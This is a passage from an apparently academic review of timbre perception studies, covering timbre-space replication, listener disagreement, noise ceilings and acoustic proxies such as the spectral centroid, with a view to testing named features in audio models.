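The same group then ran a listening test, which avoids having to line up maps from different studies. *Über die Vergleichbarkeit und Allgemeingültigkeit von Timbre Space Studien* (2015) describes how they combined original sounds from the earlier studies with natural recordings from the Vienna Symphonic Library. If timbre spaces generalise, all the trumpets should be close together, and so should all the bassoons. Instead, the sounds grouped mainly by the set they came from.

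According to a companion poster, *Zur Bedeutung von realen Instrumentalklängen für die Vergleichbarkeit von Klangfarben*, 35 people (24 of them musicians) rated all 276 pairs of 24 sounds. Ten of the sounds were Grey's, seven came from the set that Krumhansl and McAdams shared, and seven were natural recordings.

The tree diagram on the poster suggests a narrower conclusion than the researchers drew, because its clearest division is between Grey's sounds and everything else. Grey's ten sounds form a group with only one other sound, the natural bassoon. The group that the researchers attribute to Krumhansl contains five natural recordings and six synthesised sounds, and the remaining two clarinets, one natural and one synthesised, form a pair. Grey's sounds were simplified resyntheses made with 1970s technology, so listeners may have been responding to a shared sound quality that had little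 to do with the instruments. A learned feature could just as easily track how a recording was made while appearing to track its timbre.

Siddiq and colleagues also made a separate map of each set from the new ratings and compared it with the original. The agreement was mostly significant, which is encouraging because the listeners were new and heard the sounds mixed with others. If the poster labels its axes as the 2014 paper does, the spectral axis replicated in all three comparisons (p = 0.0004 for Grey, 0.025 for Krumhansl and 0.020 for McAdams). The temporal axis replicated only for Grey, and only barely (p = 0.045). Its failure to replicate for Krumhansl and McAdams was expected, because this selection contained no plucked or struck sounds.

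None of the axes from the older sets matched those from the natural recordings. The researchers concluded that the older spaces are reproducible, but that we can learn almost nothing about the timbre of real instruments from studies with synthetic sounds. Their evidence is rather weak. With seven instruments, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant, and the researchers compared unweighted maps axis by axis, although the orientation of such maps is arbitrary.

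### When the listeners or the sounds change

Lakatos (2000), in *A common perceptual space for harmonic and percussive timbres*, used natural recordings of a much wider range of sounds. One set had 17 pitched orchestral instruments, another had 18 percussion sounds, including a celesta, bamboo chimes and a tam-tam, and a third combined ten sounds from each. The listeners were 18 professional musicians and 16 people with little or no training. Lakatos found no systematic difference in how the two groups weighted the dimensions.

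The analysis, with CLASCAL, found an axis related to the centroid and another related to attack time in every set. The percussion sounds also had a third axis, but its correlation with spectral flux was only 0.14. Lakatos found that it followed listeners' ratings of "richness", for which there was no obvious acoustic measure. The following correlations, with signs removed, put these results beside the earlier ones:

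| Sounds | Centroid and brightness axis | Attack time and temporal axis | Flux and third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 16 sustained | 0.94, or 0.87 as remeasured | 0.05, axis disputed | 0.53 |
| Krumhansl, 21 synthesised | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.59, best of several measures |
| McAdams and colleagues, 18 synthesised | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Lakatos, 17 pitched | 0.92 | 0.62 | no third axis |
| Lakatos, 18 percussion | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
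| Lakatos, 20 combined | 0.75 | 0.75 | no third axis |

Brightness is the most consistent of the three. Attack also recurs, but it accounts for only 39% of the variance along its axis in Lakatos's pitched sounds, compared with 88% in the 1995 experiment. In *Music in Our Ears*, which used ratings of instruments on three notes, the first dimension correlated strongly with the logarithm of attack time.

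A feature can correlate strongly with attack time just by separating two groups of sounds. Lakatos noticed that the pitched set contained sounds that a player sustains and sounds that die away after a single impulse, with almost nothing in between. Suppose three plucked sounds have attacks of 5, 10 and 20 milliseconds and three blown sounds have attacks of 80, 160 and 320. A feature that is off for plucked sounds and on for blown ones has a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of attack time. "Blown" would be a better name for this feature than "slow attack", because it contains no information about differences within either group.

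McAdams reports a later reanalysis of Lakatos's ratings in which the relations between sounds were more stable than the interpretation of the axes. Ten sounds from each original set also appeared in the combined set, and hearing them there did not change how listeners related them to one another, except for one percussion instrument. But for the percussion sounds, the reanalysis found a temporal dimension and a dimension of either spectral density or noisiness, whereas Lakatos had found a strong correlation with the centroid in the same ratings.

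Researchers can also repeat a study with the same sounds but different listeners and conditions. In *Evidence for timbre space robustness to an uncontrolled online stimulus presentation*, Zacharakis, Hayes and colleagues (2020) repeated a laboratory study online. Sixteen musically trained listeners rated 24 acoustic, electric and synthetic tones at home, using their own headphones at a comfortable volume they chose themselves. Loudness and sound colour therefore varied between listeners, which laboratories normally try to prevent. Even so, the average ratings correlated at 0.9 with those from the laboratory.

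To compare the two three-dimensional maps, the researchers used Tucker's congruence coefficient. Applied to the distances $d_{ij}$ and $d'_{ij}$ between the same sounds on two maps, it is

$$c = \frac{\sum d_{ij}\, d'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum d_{ij}^2 \sum d_{ij}'^2}}.$$

The online and laboratory maps had a congruence of 0.97. Rotating or reflecting a map does not change its congruence with another map. The researchers cite guidelines under which values above 0.92 are fair and values above 0.95 mean that two maps are practically equivalent.

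These guidelines are too lenient here because distances are never negative, so even unrelated maps score highly. For example, distances of 3, 4 and 5 on one map and 5, 4 and 3 on the other have a correlation of −1 but a congruence of 0.92. Zacharakis and colleagues estimated by simulation that chance would give 0.90 for their maps, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The observed 0.97 is far above chance, but only about 70% of the way from chance to a perfect match. A second measure, which compared the dimensions more directly, gave 0.71.

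The best baseline is the congruence between the original researchers' laboratory maps for English and Greek speakers, which was 0.98. Moving the experiment online therefore reduced agreement very little. The researchers warn that familiar instruments may have helped, since people who recognise a violin can partly ignore how their headphones change its sound.

McAdams describes a related result from his 2010 meta-analysis with Bruno Giordano. In most published timbre spaces, instruments with similar resonating structures (such as strings) or similar means of excitation (such as plucking) occupied the same region. This pattern held across many different sets of sounds, and it doesn't depend on how researchers orient or name the axes.

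### Two dimensions, or five

Most studies report two or three dimensions, whether the sounds cover the whole orchestra or only the woodwinds. Hearing researchers debated why in October 2008 on the AUDITORY mailing list, in the thread "multidimensional scaling of timbre". Christian Stilp thought that attack and the spectral envelope were enough to organise any set of instruments, and that further dimensions appeared so rarely that they were probably artifacts of the particular instruments tested.

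Giordano (2008) replied that there were at least three possible reasons for the small number of dimensions, and that existing data could not distinguish between them. Listeners may be unable to attend to more than a few qualities at once. Noise in hearing or in responding may hide the weaker dimensions. The procedures for choosing a model may favour those with few dimensions. He added that a researcher who found six dimensions would also hesitate to show reviewers such a complicated result.

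Giordano also imagined an instrument that gives the player full control of pitch, loudness, duration, centroid and attack time. If timbre were only centroid and attack, this instrument could replace all others, but he doubted that it could reproduce the full range of musical sounds. Lakatos had similarly observed in practice that synthetic sounds varying only along the dimensions from MDS tend to sound artificial and hollow. This seems to me a strong argument that two dimensions don't fully describe timbre, though it leaves open how many more there are, or whether dimensions are the right way to describe the rest.

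In the same discussion, Guillaume Lemaitre argued that the method is somewhat circular. MDS represents dissimilarity with a few continuous dimensions, so it suits sets of fairly similar sounds that vary along a few continuous properties. Researchers can check beforehand whether their ratings are more like distances in a space or along the branches of a hierarchical tree. If the ratings fit such a tree perfectly, the two largest distances among any three sounds are equal. Lemaitre read the literature as showing that centroid and attack are among the most salient qualities in such restricted sets, which is a much weaker claim than that timbre consists of them.

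When Lakatos fitted a tree to the ratings of his percussion sounds, the sounds grouped by material and construction. Wooden and metal bars formed one cluster, metal plates another, and drums and wooden cavities a third. A continuous axis does not represent a category like "made of metal plate" very well.

There is also direct evidence that researchers keep the number of dimensions to two or three partly because they prefer models they can interpret. *Acoustic Correlates of Auditory Object and Event Perception* (2019), a study of voices, instruments and environmental sounds, kept three dimensions and dropped a fourth, partly because it was hard to interpret. In the 1995 experiment, researchers had passed over a six-dimensional model that scored better. For the combined set, Lakatos reports selecting two dimensions with specificities, which scored −6,783 on the Bayesian information criterion,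 although six dimensions without specificities scored better, at −6,841. The criterion doesn't always favour larger models, though. For the pitched set, two dimensions with specificities scored better by a wide margin.

One way to look for further dimensions is to remove differences in the familiar ones. Lakatos suggested choosing sounds that have similar centroids and attack times but that listeners still hear as different. In the 2008 discussion, James Beauchamp described such an experiment, with instrument sounds adjusted to have the same centroid, attack and decay. Fitting listeners' ratings still took two dimensions for static tones and three for tones that changed over time. For the changing tones, variation in the centroid correlated with one dimension at 0.68 to 0.83. These correlations are much higher than those for flux in ordinary sets of sounds, which suggests that listeners do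 hear change over time but that larger differences usually obscure it.

Another way is to collect more data. Elliott, Hamilton and Theunissen (2013), in *Acoustic structure of the five perceptual dimensions of timbre in orchestral instrument tones*, used 42 sustained orchestral tones, about twice the usual number. McAdams explains that each listener rated only some of the 861 possible pairs. The researchers selected five dimensions using cross-validation, which tests whether a model predicts ratings it was not fitted to. A separate analysis of listeners' ratings on verbal scales also gave five dimensions.

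Cross-validation answers part of Giordano's objection, because a dimension that only fits noise won't help predict new ratings. The result is good evidence that two or three dimensions are too few for sustained orchestral tones, but it doesn't establish that timbre in general has five. The set left out plucked and struck instruments. Nobody has shown that the same additional axes appear with another large set of sounds, so for now the extra dimensions have the same status as flux.

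### Errors in the measurements

Every correlation between an axis and a descriptor also depends on the software computing the descriptor correctly. In *A Performance Evaluation of the Timbre Toolbox and the MIRtoolbox*, Kazazis, Esterer and colleagues (2017) tested two of the most popular packages on synthetic sounds whose true descriptor values they could calculate.

They first found several bugs in the Timbre Toolbox that researchers had not noticed in earlier publications. The toolbox computed spectral spread, skewness, kurtosis and slope incorrectly in most of its sound models. Some parts assumed a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz regardless of the file's actual rate. It also returned some results, including the centroid, in normalised units without warning, which had misled at least one user. Its formula for inharmonicity was also conceptually flawed. For a 100 Hz tone, it counted a partial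 at 190 Hz as more inharmonic than one at 150 Hz, although 190 Hz is only 10 Hz from the nearest harmonic and 150 Hz is 50 Hz away, the maximum possible.

After fixing most of these problems, they measured the remaining errors. The centroid was accurate in both packages, with an error of 1.2% in the Timbre Toolbox and 3.6% in MIRtoolbox. For attack time, the errors were 24% and 22%. Both packages mostly overestimated attacks shorter than about 40 milliseconds and underestimated longer ones, which makes plucked and blown sounds look more alike than they are. Spectral irregularity, the descriptor that best matched Krumhansl's third axis, had an error of 31% in MIRtoolbox.

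This gives brightness another advantage, since it has both a recurring axis and a descriptor that software measures well. Software error may explain some of the variation in attack correlations between studies, but an error of this size can hardly explain a fall from 0.94 to 0.05. Because of this error, a researcher who finds a weak correlation between a feature and attack time should measure attack a second way before rejecting "attack" as the feature's name.

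### A fair target for a feature

The safest target is the pattern of dissimilarity ratings that listeners gave to particular pairs of sounds. This pattern replicated with new listeners, with uncontrolled headphones and when very different sounds were added, and using it doesn't require deciding how to rotate or name an axis. But overall dissimilarity reflects every quality that listeners noticed, so a feature for one quality should account for only part of it.

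For a feature named "bright", the brightness axis is also a reasonable target if the researcher uses several spaces and checks which end of the axis is bright in each. A feature could match a single space by responding to something peculiar to that set of sounds, like the quality that separated Grey's sounds from the rest. The centroid's correlation with the axis is a useful benchmark. A feature that reached 0.85 would do better than the centroid on Lakatos's combined set (0.75) but worse on the pitched set (0.92), so the same correlation could support the name on one set and cast doubt on it on the other.

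A feature named "sharp attack" can fairly be tested against the temporal axis, but the test should also examine sustained sounds separately from plucked or struck ones. Otherwise, a feature that only detects plucking will pass.

I would not use any published third axis to accept or reject a feature named "spectral flux". The axis means different things in different studies, and McAdams reports that an experiment with purpose-built sounds did not confirm it. A feature could track changes in the spectrum perfectly and still not match the axis, or it could match Krumhansl's version by tracking jaggedness instead.

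No shared dimension corresponds to the bell-like feature in MusicGen. Among the 20 sounds in Lakatos's combined set, only the tympani and a violin played with short, accented bow strokes had higher specificity than the tubular bell. Much of what made the bell distinctive to listeners was therefore outside the two dimensions. To test the feature, a researcher would have to compare it with ratings of several bells and other ringing sounds.

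## What disagreement between listeners means for a feature's score

Researchers nearly always compare a feature with dissimilarity ratings averaged over a group of listeners. Suppose one listener puts a trombone and a bassoon 3 points apart and another puts them 7 points apart. The average of 5 may be a good estimate of a difference they both hear, or it may not describe what either of them hears. How to interpret a feature's correlation with the average depends on which is true.

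### Why listeners disagree

Listeners can disagree for at least three reasons. People are inconsistent, so someone who rates the difference between two sounds 3 today might rate it 5 tomorrow. People also differ in stable ways, such as one always giving more weight to attack and another to brightness. And they may interpret the instruction differently, since "how different are these sounds?" can refer to the sounds or to the instruments that made them.

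Repeated trials measure how inconsistent each listener is. In *Pitch and Timbre Interfere When Both Are Parametrically Varied*, eight listeners rated every pair of ten synthetic sounds six times, so the spread of a listener's six ratings for a pair gives this measure. Repetition becomes time-consuming with a larger set of sounds. Six rounds of the 1995 experiment by McAdams and colleagues would have taken at least three hours per person.

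Stable differences between listeners show up only in individual ratings, preferably from more than one session. There is good evidence for such differences in other kinds of listening. *The diversity of auditory frequency-weighting profiles* used more than 212,000 judgments of changes between random chords to estimate how much each listener relied on each frequency band. The profiles varied widely between people and were stable over time. They also differed between tasks in the same person, so a profile measured with one task may not predict how that person judges timbre.

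Researchers have to vary the instructions they give listeners to find out whether the wording matters. *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre* notes that none of the earlier timbre studies it cites reported telling listeners to rate acoustic quality. It also describes an experiment by Melara and colleagues, with other kinds of stimuli, in which the wording changed which distance measure best fitted the ratings. Straight-line distance fitted best when people judged the overall impression, while the sum of the differences along the dimensions fitted best when they attended to each dimension separately. In the paper's own experiments, agreement between listeners fell sharply for pairs that combined a recorded instrument with an unfamiliar, digitally transformed sound. Perhaps listeners had to decide for themselves how much it mattered that only one of the two was a real instrument.

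The three reasons can also interact, since a vague task can increase what looks like random error. *Effect of Task Constraints on the Perceptual Evaluation of Violins* reports that violinists are consistent in their own preferences and tend to agree that they want qualities such as richness, but disagree about the violins, probably because they evaluate the same quality in different ways. Saitis (2015), in *Perceptual evaluation of violins*, adds that a player who tries a broader range of music and bowing experiences more of what an instrument can do. When the researchers restricted the task to certain notes and registers, players became more consistent with themselves.

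### Five classes of listeners

Latent class models are used to find stable differences in individual ratings. A single odd rating could be a mistake, but a listener's ratings are unlikely to follow brightness across 153 pairs by accident.

To decide how many classes they needed, McAdams and colleagues simulated ratings from a model with a given number of classes and checked whether adding a class improved the fit to the real ratings more than it did to the simulated ones. Five classes were enough. The model assigned 68 of the 84 classified listeners to a class with a probability above 95%, and only four with a probability below 65%. The classes had these weights:

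| Class | Listeners | Attack | Brightness | Flux | Specificities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 1.18 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.05 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 17 | 1.24 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 0.88 |

The researchers attribute the difference between classes 1 and 2 mainly to how people used the rating scale. That difference doesn't matter when testing a feature, because correlation is unaffected by scale. The difference between classes 4 and 5 matters more, because class 5 gave brightness more than two and a half times the weight that class 4 did.

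This is enough to change which sounds are most alike. In the 1995 space, the bassoon has the same attack as the trombone but is much brighter. The hybrid vibrone is about as dull as the trombone but has a faster attack. With the published positions and weights, the trombone is closer to the bassoon for class 4 (3.2, versus 4.6 to the vibrone) and closer to the vibrone for class 5 (3.9, versus 4.3 to the bassoon), so no single set of distances can be right for both classes.

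McAdams and colleagues had expected musicians to use more dimensions than nonmusicians and to weight them more evenly. They found that the mix of musical training differed somewhat between classes, but training did not clearly separate them. Class 4, for example, contained seven professionals, seven nonmusicians and three amateurs. These counts may be unreliable, because the paper lists 22 nonmusicians among the 84 listeners but also reports recruiting 28, dropping nine and failing to classify three, which leaves 16.

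Wedin and Goude, and Miller and Carterette, had also found no systematic link between training and weights. Serafini found a link in a study of Javanese percussion, but only when listeners heard melodies. With melodies, people who had played in a gamelan, a Javanese percussion orchestra, focused more on the attack than other musicians did. McAdams suggests that training matters little because everyone recognises sound sources in daily life and so is an expert to some degree, though people differ in which features they are sensitive to.

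Training did affect precision. The variance of the ratings around the model's distances was 2.75 for professionals, 3.64 for amateurs and 3.53 for nonmusicians. This fits with results from *The Timbre Perception Test (TPT)* (Lee and Müllensiefen, 2020), in which people use a slider to reproduce sounds they have heard. Scores correlated at 0.79 between two sittings and at 0.63 with self-reported musical sophistication. So musicians may well be more accurate than other people without agreeing on which qualities matter most.

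The classes are weaker evidence of stable differences between listeners than they look, because everyone took part in only one session. People in classes 1 and 2 may have attended to several qualities at once, or, as the researchers suggest, they may have shifted their attention between qualities during the session, which would average out to equal weights. A second session would at least show whether people stay in the same class.

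### Merging 31 sortings into one

Sorting sounds into groups is much faster than rating pairs. In *Time–Frequency Scattering Accurately Models Auditory Similarities Between Instrumental Playing Techniques*, Lostanlen, El-Hajj and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to sort 78 notes. Rating every pair would have taken 3,003 ratings. The notes came from 15 orchestral instruments, some with mutes or unusual playing techniques. Two professors of composition had already removed notes that they thought no other instrument could imitate. Participants worked at home, pointing at dots on a screen to play the notes and giving similar notes the same colour.

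The participants each made between 3 and 19 groups, with a median of 10. To merge the sortings, the researchers treated each group as a link between its notes. They then used an algorithm to divide the notes into 19 clusters, trying to keep the clusters similar in size and to split as few of the original groups as possible. Nineteen was the most groups any participant had made, so the merged sorting has almost twice as many groups as the typical participant's.

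Lostanlen and colleagues describe the result as a consensus that discards variability between people. That variability is of two different kinds. Someone who made three groups may have put every boundary where someone who made 19 also put one, but stopped dividing sooner. Or the two people may have sorted by different qualities, so that their groups cut across each other. They disagree about which notes are alike only in the second case.

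The researchers trained a similarity measure on the consensus and tested it against each person's own sorting. For each note, they used the measure to find the five nearest notes. On average, 99.0% of these were in the same group as the note being tested, with a standard deviation across people of about one percentage point. This is weak evidence that the consensus suits everyone, because the test makes agreement easy. The researchers had expanded the 78 sorted notes to 9,346, about 120 for each, by assuming that all notes with the same instrument, mute and technique belong together. A measure that always picked notes with the same instrument, mute and technique at another pitch or loudness would score close to 100% for every participant, however they had sorted the notes. A stricter test would exclude notes made in the same way as the one being tested.

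### The noise ceiling

When ratings are unreliable, even a perfect feature cannot correlate perfectly with them. The highest score any feature could reach is called the noise ceiling, which researchers can estimate from how closely the listeners agree.

Suppose they divide the listeners into two halves at random, average the ratings within each half and find that the two sets of averages correlate at 0.60. This underestimates the reliability of the full average, because each half contains only half of the listeners. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

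$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1 + r} = \frac{2 \times 0.60}{1 + 0.60} = 0.75.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the halves and $\rho$ is the reliability, the share of the variance in the average ratings that is not error. A feature that matched the error-free part exactly would correlate with the average ratings at $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. If differences in a feature's activity correlate with the ratings at 0.70, the feature reaches 0.70/0.87, or about 81%, of that maximum. It explains 0.49 of the variance out of a possible 0.75, or about 65%, so it matters which figure a researcher reports.

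This calculation assumes that both halves estimate the same underlying dissimilarities with equally large errors, and that one listener's errors are unrelated to another's and to the feature. If the sounds differ slightly in loudness and everyone responds to that, the formula counts the response as signal. The calculation also assumes that the listeners represent the people the claim is about. With about twenty sounds, the split-half correlation is uncertain. It also depends on how the listeners are divided, so researchers should average it over many random splits.

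A high ceiling does not require much agreement between individuals. If the ratings of any two listeners correlate at $\bar{r}$ on average, the reliability of an average over $k$ listeners is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}.$$

In *Automatic Assessment of Tone Quality in Violin Music Performance*, the average correlation between listeners' brightness ratings of violin tones was only 0.25. The combined ratings still had a reliability of 0.7, measured by Cronbach's alpha. With that correlation, the formula for alpha gives 0.70 for seven listeners and 0.90 for 27.

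With 20 listeners, the reliability of 0.75 in the worked example requires an average correlation between listeners of just 0.13. A typical listener's ratings would then correlate with the error-free part at about 0.36, while the feature would correlate with it at 0.81. The feature would therefore predict the group's ratings much better than most of its members do, but this is little evidence about whether it matches how any one of them hears.

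### What an average can hide

The formula treats everything that listeners don't share as error. Suppose instead that half of them judge only by brightness and the other half only by attack, with no inconsistency at all. Call the two sets of ratings $B$ and $A$, and assume that they are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The average is $M = (A + B)/2$, and a feature that matches $B$ perfectly has a correlation with it of

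$$\mathrm{corr}(B, M) = \frac{\sigma^2/2}{\sigma \cdot \sigma/\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

A researcher who saw only this number might conclude that "brightness" is a mediocre name for the feature, though it is exactly right for half of the listeners. A feature that responded equally to brightness and attack would correlate perfectly with the average across listeners, but at only 0.71 with each listener.

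The noise ceiling does not reveal this. With ten listeners of each kind, random halves usually contain a similar mixture, and their averages correlate at about 0.91. This puts the ceiling at about 0.98. The brightness feature scores well below that, and the gap appears to come from something other than noise.

A feature scores lower when fewer listeners judge by the quality it captures. If one listener in six judged by brightness and the rest by attack, a perfect brightness feature would correlate with the average judgment at only 0.20. Class 5 in the 1995 experiment also contained one in six listeners, but the effect there would be much smaller because every class gave some weight to every dimension.

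Correlating the feature with each listener separately would reveal the problem. In the example with two equal groups, the correlations would be 1 for half of the listeners and 0 for the rest. A feature that matched everyone moderately well could have the same correlation with the listeners' average, but its individual correlations would all be similar. Random error would make this difference harder to see, so the method works best when each person rates many pairs or rates the same pairs more than once.

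### Error, or part of the concept

One position is that disagreement is error and researchers should average it away. A label such as "bright timbre" names no particular listener, so people naturally read it as a claim about listeners in general. Average ratings are also much more reliable than one person's, and they replicate well. For example, the laboratory and online ratings of the same tones had a correlation of 0.9. Lostanlen and colleagues take this position for practical purposes. They wanted a consensus, so they did not record participants' age or musical background.

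The opposing view is that disagreement is part of the concept. If some people hear two sounds as alike because of their brightness and others hear them as different because of their attack, a description of timbre that leaves this out is incomplete. On this view, researchers should test a feature against groups of listeners, or against the whole distribution of ratings for each pair. For example, 60% of people might find the trombone closer to the bassoon and 40% closer to the vibrone. Lostanlen and colleagues note that their method could also learn from one person's sorting, so a composer could get a personal search tool by sorting notes for 30 to 60 minutes.

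Testing against five classes gives each feature five chances to match, and an SAE may have thousands of features, so some will match a class by luck. Researchers can guard against this by forming the classes with one set of sounds and testing the features on another. Each class also needs its own noise ceiling. Class 3 had only three members, and if their ratings correlated with each other at 0.25, the ceiling would be about 0.71.

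The best way to handle disagreement depends on its cause. Averaging suits inconsistency but hides stable differences between listeners, and when listeners interpret the instruction differently, the best remedy is a clearer instruction. Repeated trials can show how much averaging would hide. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.45. If each person's ratings from two sessions correlate at 0.50, the correlation between the stable parts of the two people's ratings is about 0.45/0.50, or 0.90, and averaging hides little. If each person's sessions correlate at 0.80, that correlation is only about 0.56, and averaging hides a good deal.

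### Which datasets kept individual ratings

The most convenient collection of timbre ratings does not allow any of these checks, because every rating in it is an average across listeners. *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings* (Tian, Lattner and Saitis, 2025) uses 21 datasets from 11 studies, with 6 to 40 listeners each. Adding artificial noise to the averages can test how robust a learned metric is, but it cannot recover how the listeners differed. The listener counts also need checking before anyone uses them to estimate reliability, because Tian and colleagues list 22 for the 1995 experiment, in which McAdams and colleagues analysed ratings from 88 people.

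Several of these studies must once have had each listener's ratings, because Grey used INDSCAL, McAdams and colleagues and Lakatos used CLASCAL, and both methods need individual ratings. The same is true of the INDSCAL studies by Wedin and Goude, Miller and Carterette, and Serafini, which are not in the collection. Other studies averaged the ratings before their main analysis. *Music in Our Ears*, for example, combined ratings across listeners and across three notes, and used the combined ratings from then on.

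The sorting study is the clearest exception, because Lostanlen and colleagues published the anonymised responses of all 31 participants. A researcher could check, for each participant, whether a feature's activity is more similar for sounds that person grouped together than for sounds they separated. The results would show whether the feature fits most participants' groupings moderately well or a few participants' groupings closely. The study recorded nothing about participants' backgrounds, so the researcher couldn't tell what kind of listeners those few were.

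## Acoustic measurements and words as stand-ins for timbre

Researchers can also test a feature without similarity ratings by comparing it with acoustic measurements or with words. Software can supply both for thousands of features, but they can replace listeners only to the extent that they match what listeners hear. Brightness is the best case for checking this because it has both a common word and a standard measurement, the spectral centroid.

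### A probe for the centroid

Paek and colleagues trained SAEs on the compressed lists of numbers inside three audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound and then rebuild it. They used acoustic measurements to interpret the features because, they argued, the usual ways of naming features work badly here. They gave two reasons: a single item in a compressed sequence means little by itself, unlike a word in a text, and audio models were not yet good enough at describing what the clips that activate a feature have in common.

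Their codecs were EnCodec, WavTokenizer and the one behind DiffRhythm, a model that generates songs. The 31 hours of audio were nearly all four-part chorales, pop and rock singing, and drums, with less than an hour of solo guitar and piano. Software measured the pitch, loudness and centroid of the sound over time. The researchers sorted pitch into 66 bins, one per note, and sorted loudness and centroid into 20 bins of equal width. A probe then predicted the bin from the SAE's features:

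$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W f + b).$$

This linear probe uses softmax to produce the probabilities, and $f$ is the list of feature activations, rescaled to keep its overall size constant. Feature $j$ adds $W_{kj} f_j$ to the score of bin $k$, so we can look up which features push the prediction towards a high centroid.

On test recordings, the probes found the right pitch bin 75% to 87% of the time. For loudness, accuracy was 56% to 63% with EnCodec and 17% to 49% with the other two codecs. For the centroid, which the researchers label "timbre", accuracy was 17% to 46%.

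Guessing among 20 equally full bins would be right 5% of the time, but bins of equal width are rarely equally full. If 30% of the audio fell into one bin, a probe that always chose that bin would score 30%. The researchers don't report the score from always choosing the fullest bin, so the lower figures may mean very little. But accuracy also counts a near miss as a complete failure, so a probe that was always one bin too high would score zero even though it followed the centroid closely. A correlation between the predicted and measured centroid would have avoided both problems.

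Bins of equal width also fit hearing poorly. To make a steady tone sound twice as bright, listeners raise its centroid by a little less than a factor of two. If the probe's bins were 500 Hz wide, moves from 500 to 1,000 Hz and from 5,000 to 5,500 Hz would each count as one bin, even though the first would roughly double the brightness and the second would change it much less.

The researchers also tried steering the sound by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for one bin to the feature activations and decoding the result. They show a chorale chord steered separately toward the note C5, a high centroid and a low loudness, at four strengths each. They report that the change was mostly confined to the targeted property, but they give no figures for this and ran no listening test. Each set of weights also covers many features, so the result gives little evidence about any single feature.

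These experiments link the SAE's features to the centroid, but not to timbre as people hear it. Paek and colleagues note that the centroid is a simplified proxy, a caveat that is easy to forget. They also followed DiffRhythm through the 32 steps in which it generates a song and reported that pitch settles first, then timbre, then loudness. "Timbre" here means the centroid as predicted by a probe that picks the right bin less than half the time. Other aspects of timbre, such as roughness or the sharpness of attacks, could settle at quite different steps.

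### How well the centroid predicts brightness

The studies that Paek and colleagues cite for the proxy include Schubert and Wolfe's *Does Timbral Brightness Scale with Frequency and Spectral Centroid?* (2006). Schubert and Wolfe asked whether brightness depends on the centroid itself or on the centroid's ratio to the fundamental, the frequency that determines a note's pitch. Playing a recording at half speed halves both the centroid and the fundamental, so if brightness depended on the ratio, the slowed version would sound as bright as the original, which seems wrong.

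Sixteen people compared pairs of synthesised notes and rated the difference in brightness on a five-point scale. The notes were up to three octaves apart, and nobody asked the listeners to ignore pitch. Their ratings correlated at 0.513 with the difference in the logarithm of the centroid, but at only 0.030 with the corresponding difference for the ratio.

The centroid difference predicts the group's average rating very well and a single response only moderately. The paper lists the average rating for each of 18 pairs, and these averages correlate with the centroid difference at about 0.97. The correlation of 0.513, which accounts for only 26% of the variance, must describe individual responses, because the reported significance levels imply several hundred data points. The choice of sounds helped, because the researchers had picked the two synthesiser voices that a panel of musicians found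 most different in brightness.

Pitch complicates this result. The listeners also rated which note was higher, and these ratings correlated at 0.507 with the centroid and at 0.443 with brightness. With the pitch ratings held constant, the correlation between centroid and brightness falls from 0.513 to about 0.37. In one pair, the notes were two octaves apart but had nearly the same centroid, 704 Hz for a loud, low "trumpet" and 695 Hz for a soft, higher "piccolo". Listeners rated them almost equally bright, with an average difference of 0.06 on a scale from −2 to 2. Real piccolos sound bright because they play so high, although their upper harmonics are weak. At the trumpet's pitch, the synthesised piccolo was the dullest voice the listeners heard.

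Saitis and Siedenburg (2020), in *Brightness perception for musical instrument sounds*, removed pitch from the question by using 14 orchestral notes on the same E flat, adjusted to equal loudness. Forty listeners with substantial experience in music and audio rated how different each pair sounded overall and how different it sounded in brightness alone. They also rated the brightness of each sound directly, with a row of sliders that let them compare several sounds at once. The researchers did not define brightness, but played a cello note with its high or low frequencies filtered out as an example. The judgments correlated with the two standard descriptors as follows:

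| Judgment | Centroid | Log attack time |
|---|---|---|
| Overall dissimilarity, first dimension | 0.30 | −0.73 |
| Overall dissimilarity, second dimension | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Brightness dissimilarity, one dimension | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Direct brightness ratings | 0.87 | 0.09 |

Researchers would normally interpret the second dimension of overall dissimilarity as brightness. Its correlation with the direct brightness ratings was only 0.77, so the centroid predicted rated brightness better than the timbre space did on these sounds. Direct ratings are therefore a better target for a researcher testing a "bright" feature. Listeners also agreed most on direct ratings, with an average correlation between two people of almost 0.8, compared with 0.72 for overall dissimilarity and 0.63 for brightness dissimilarity. This agreement is much higher than the 0.25 for violin tones, probably because orchestral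 instruments differ more from one another.

Listeners' knowledge of the instruments had little influence on their brightness ratings. A model with 34 acoustic descriptors explained 85% of the variance in ratings of both overall dissimilarity and brightness dissimilarity. Adding the instrument's family and how the player produces the note raised this to 92% for overall dissimilarity, but only to 86% for brightness. For example, listeners rated a marimba and a vibraphone as more alike overall than the acoustic descriptors predicted, presumably because they recognised both as percussion. Brightness is therefore unusually well suited to an acoustic stand-in, so success with it doesn't guarantee success with other qualities.

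The centroid does not fully capture even brightness. When Saitis and Siedenburg fitted two dimensions to the brightness comparisons, the second dimension correlated with attack time at −0.64. They suspected that listeners could not ignore other differences between the sounds. But Saitis, Siedenburg and Reuter, in *Revisiting timbral brightness perception*, found that when two sounds have very similar centroids, listeners tend to hear the one with the faster attack as brighter. Their results with synthetic sounds suggest that the movement of the centroid during the onset plays a part. A feature that tracked perceived brightness perfectly should therefore order some pairs of sounds differently from the centroid, and a researcher who used only the centroid would count these differences as errors.

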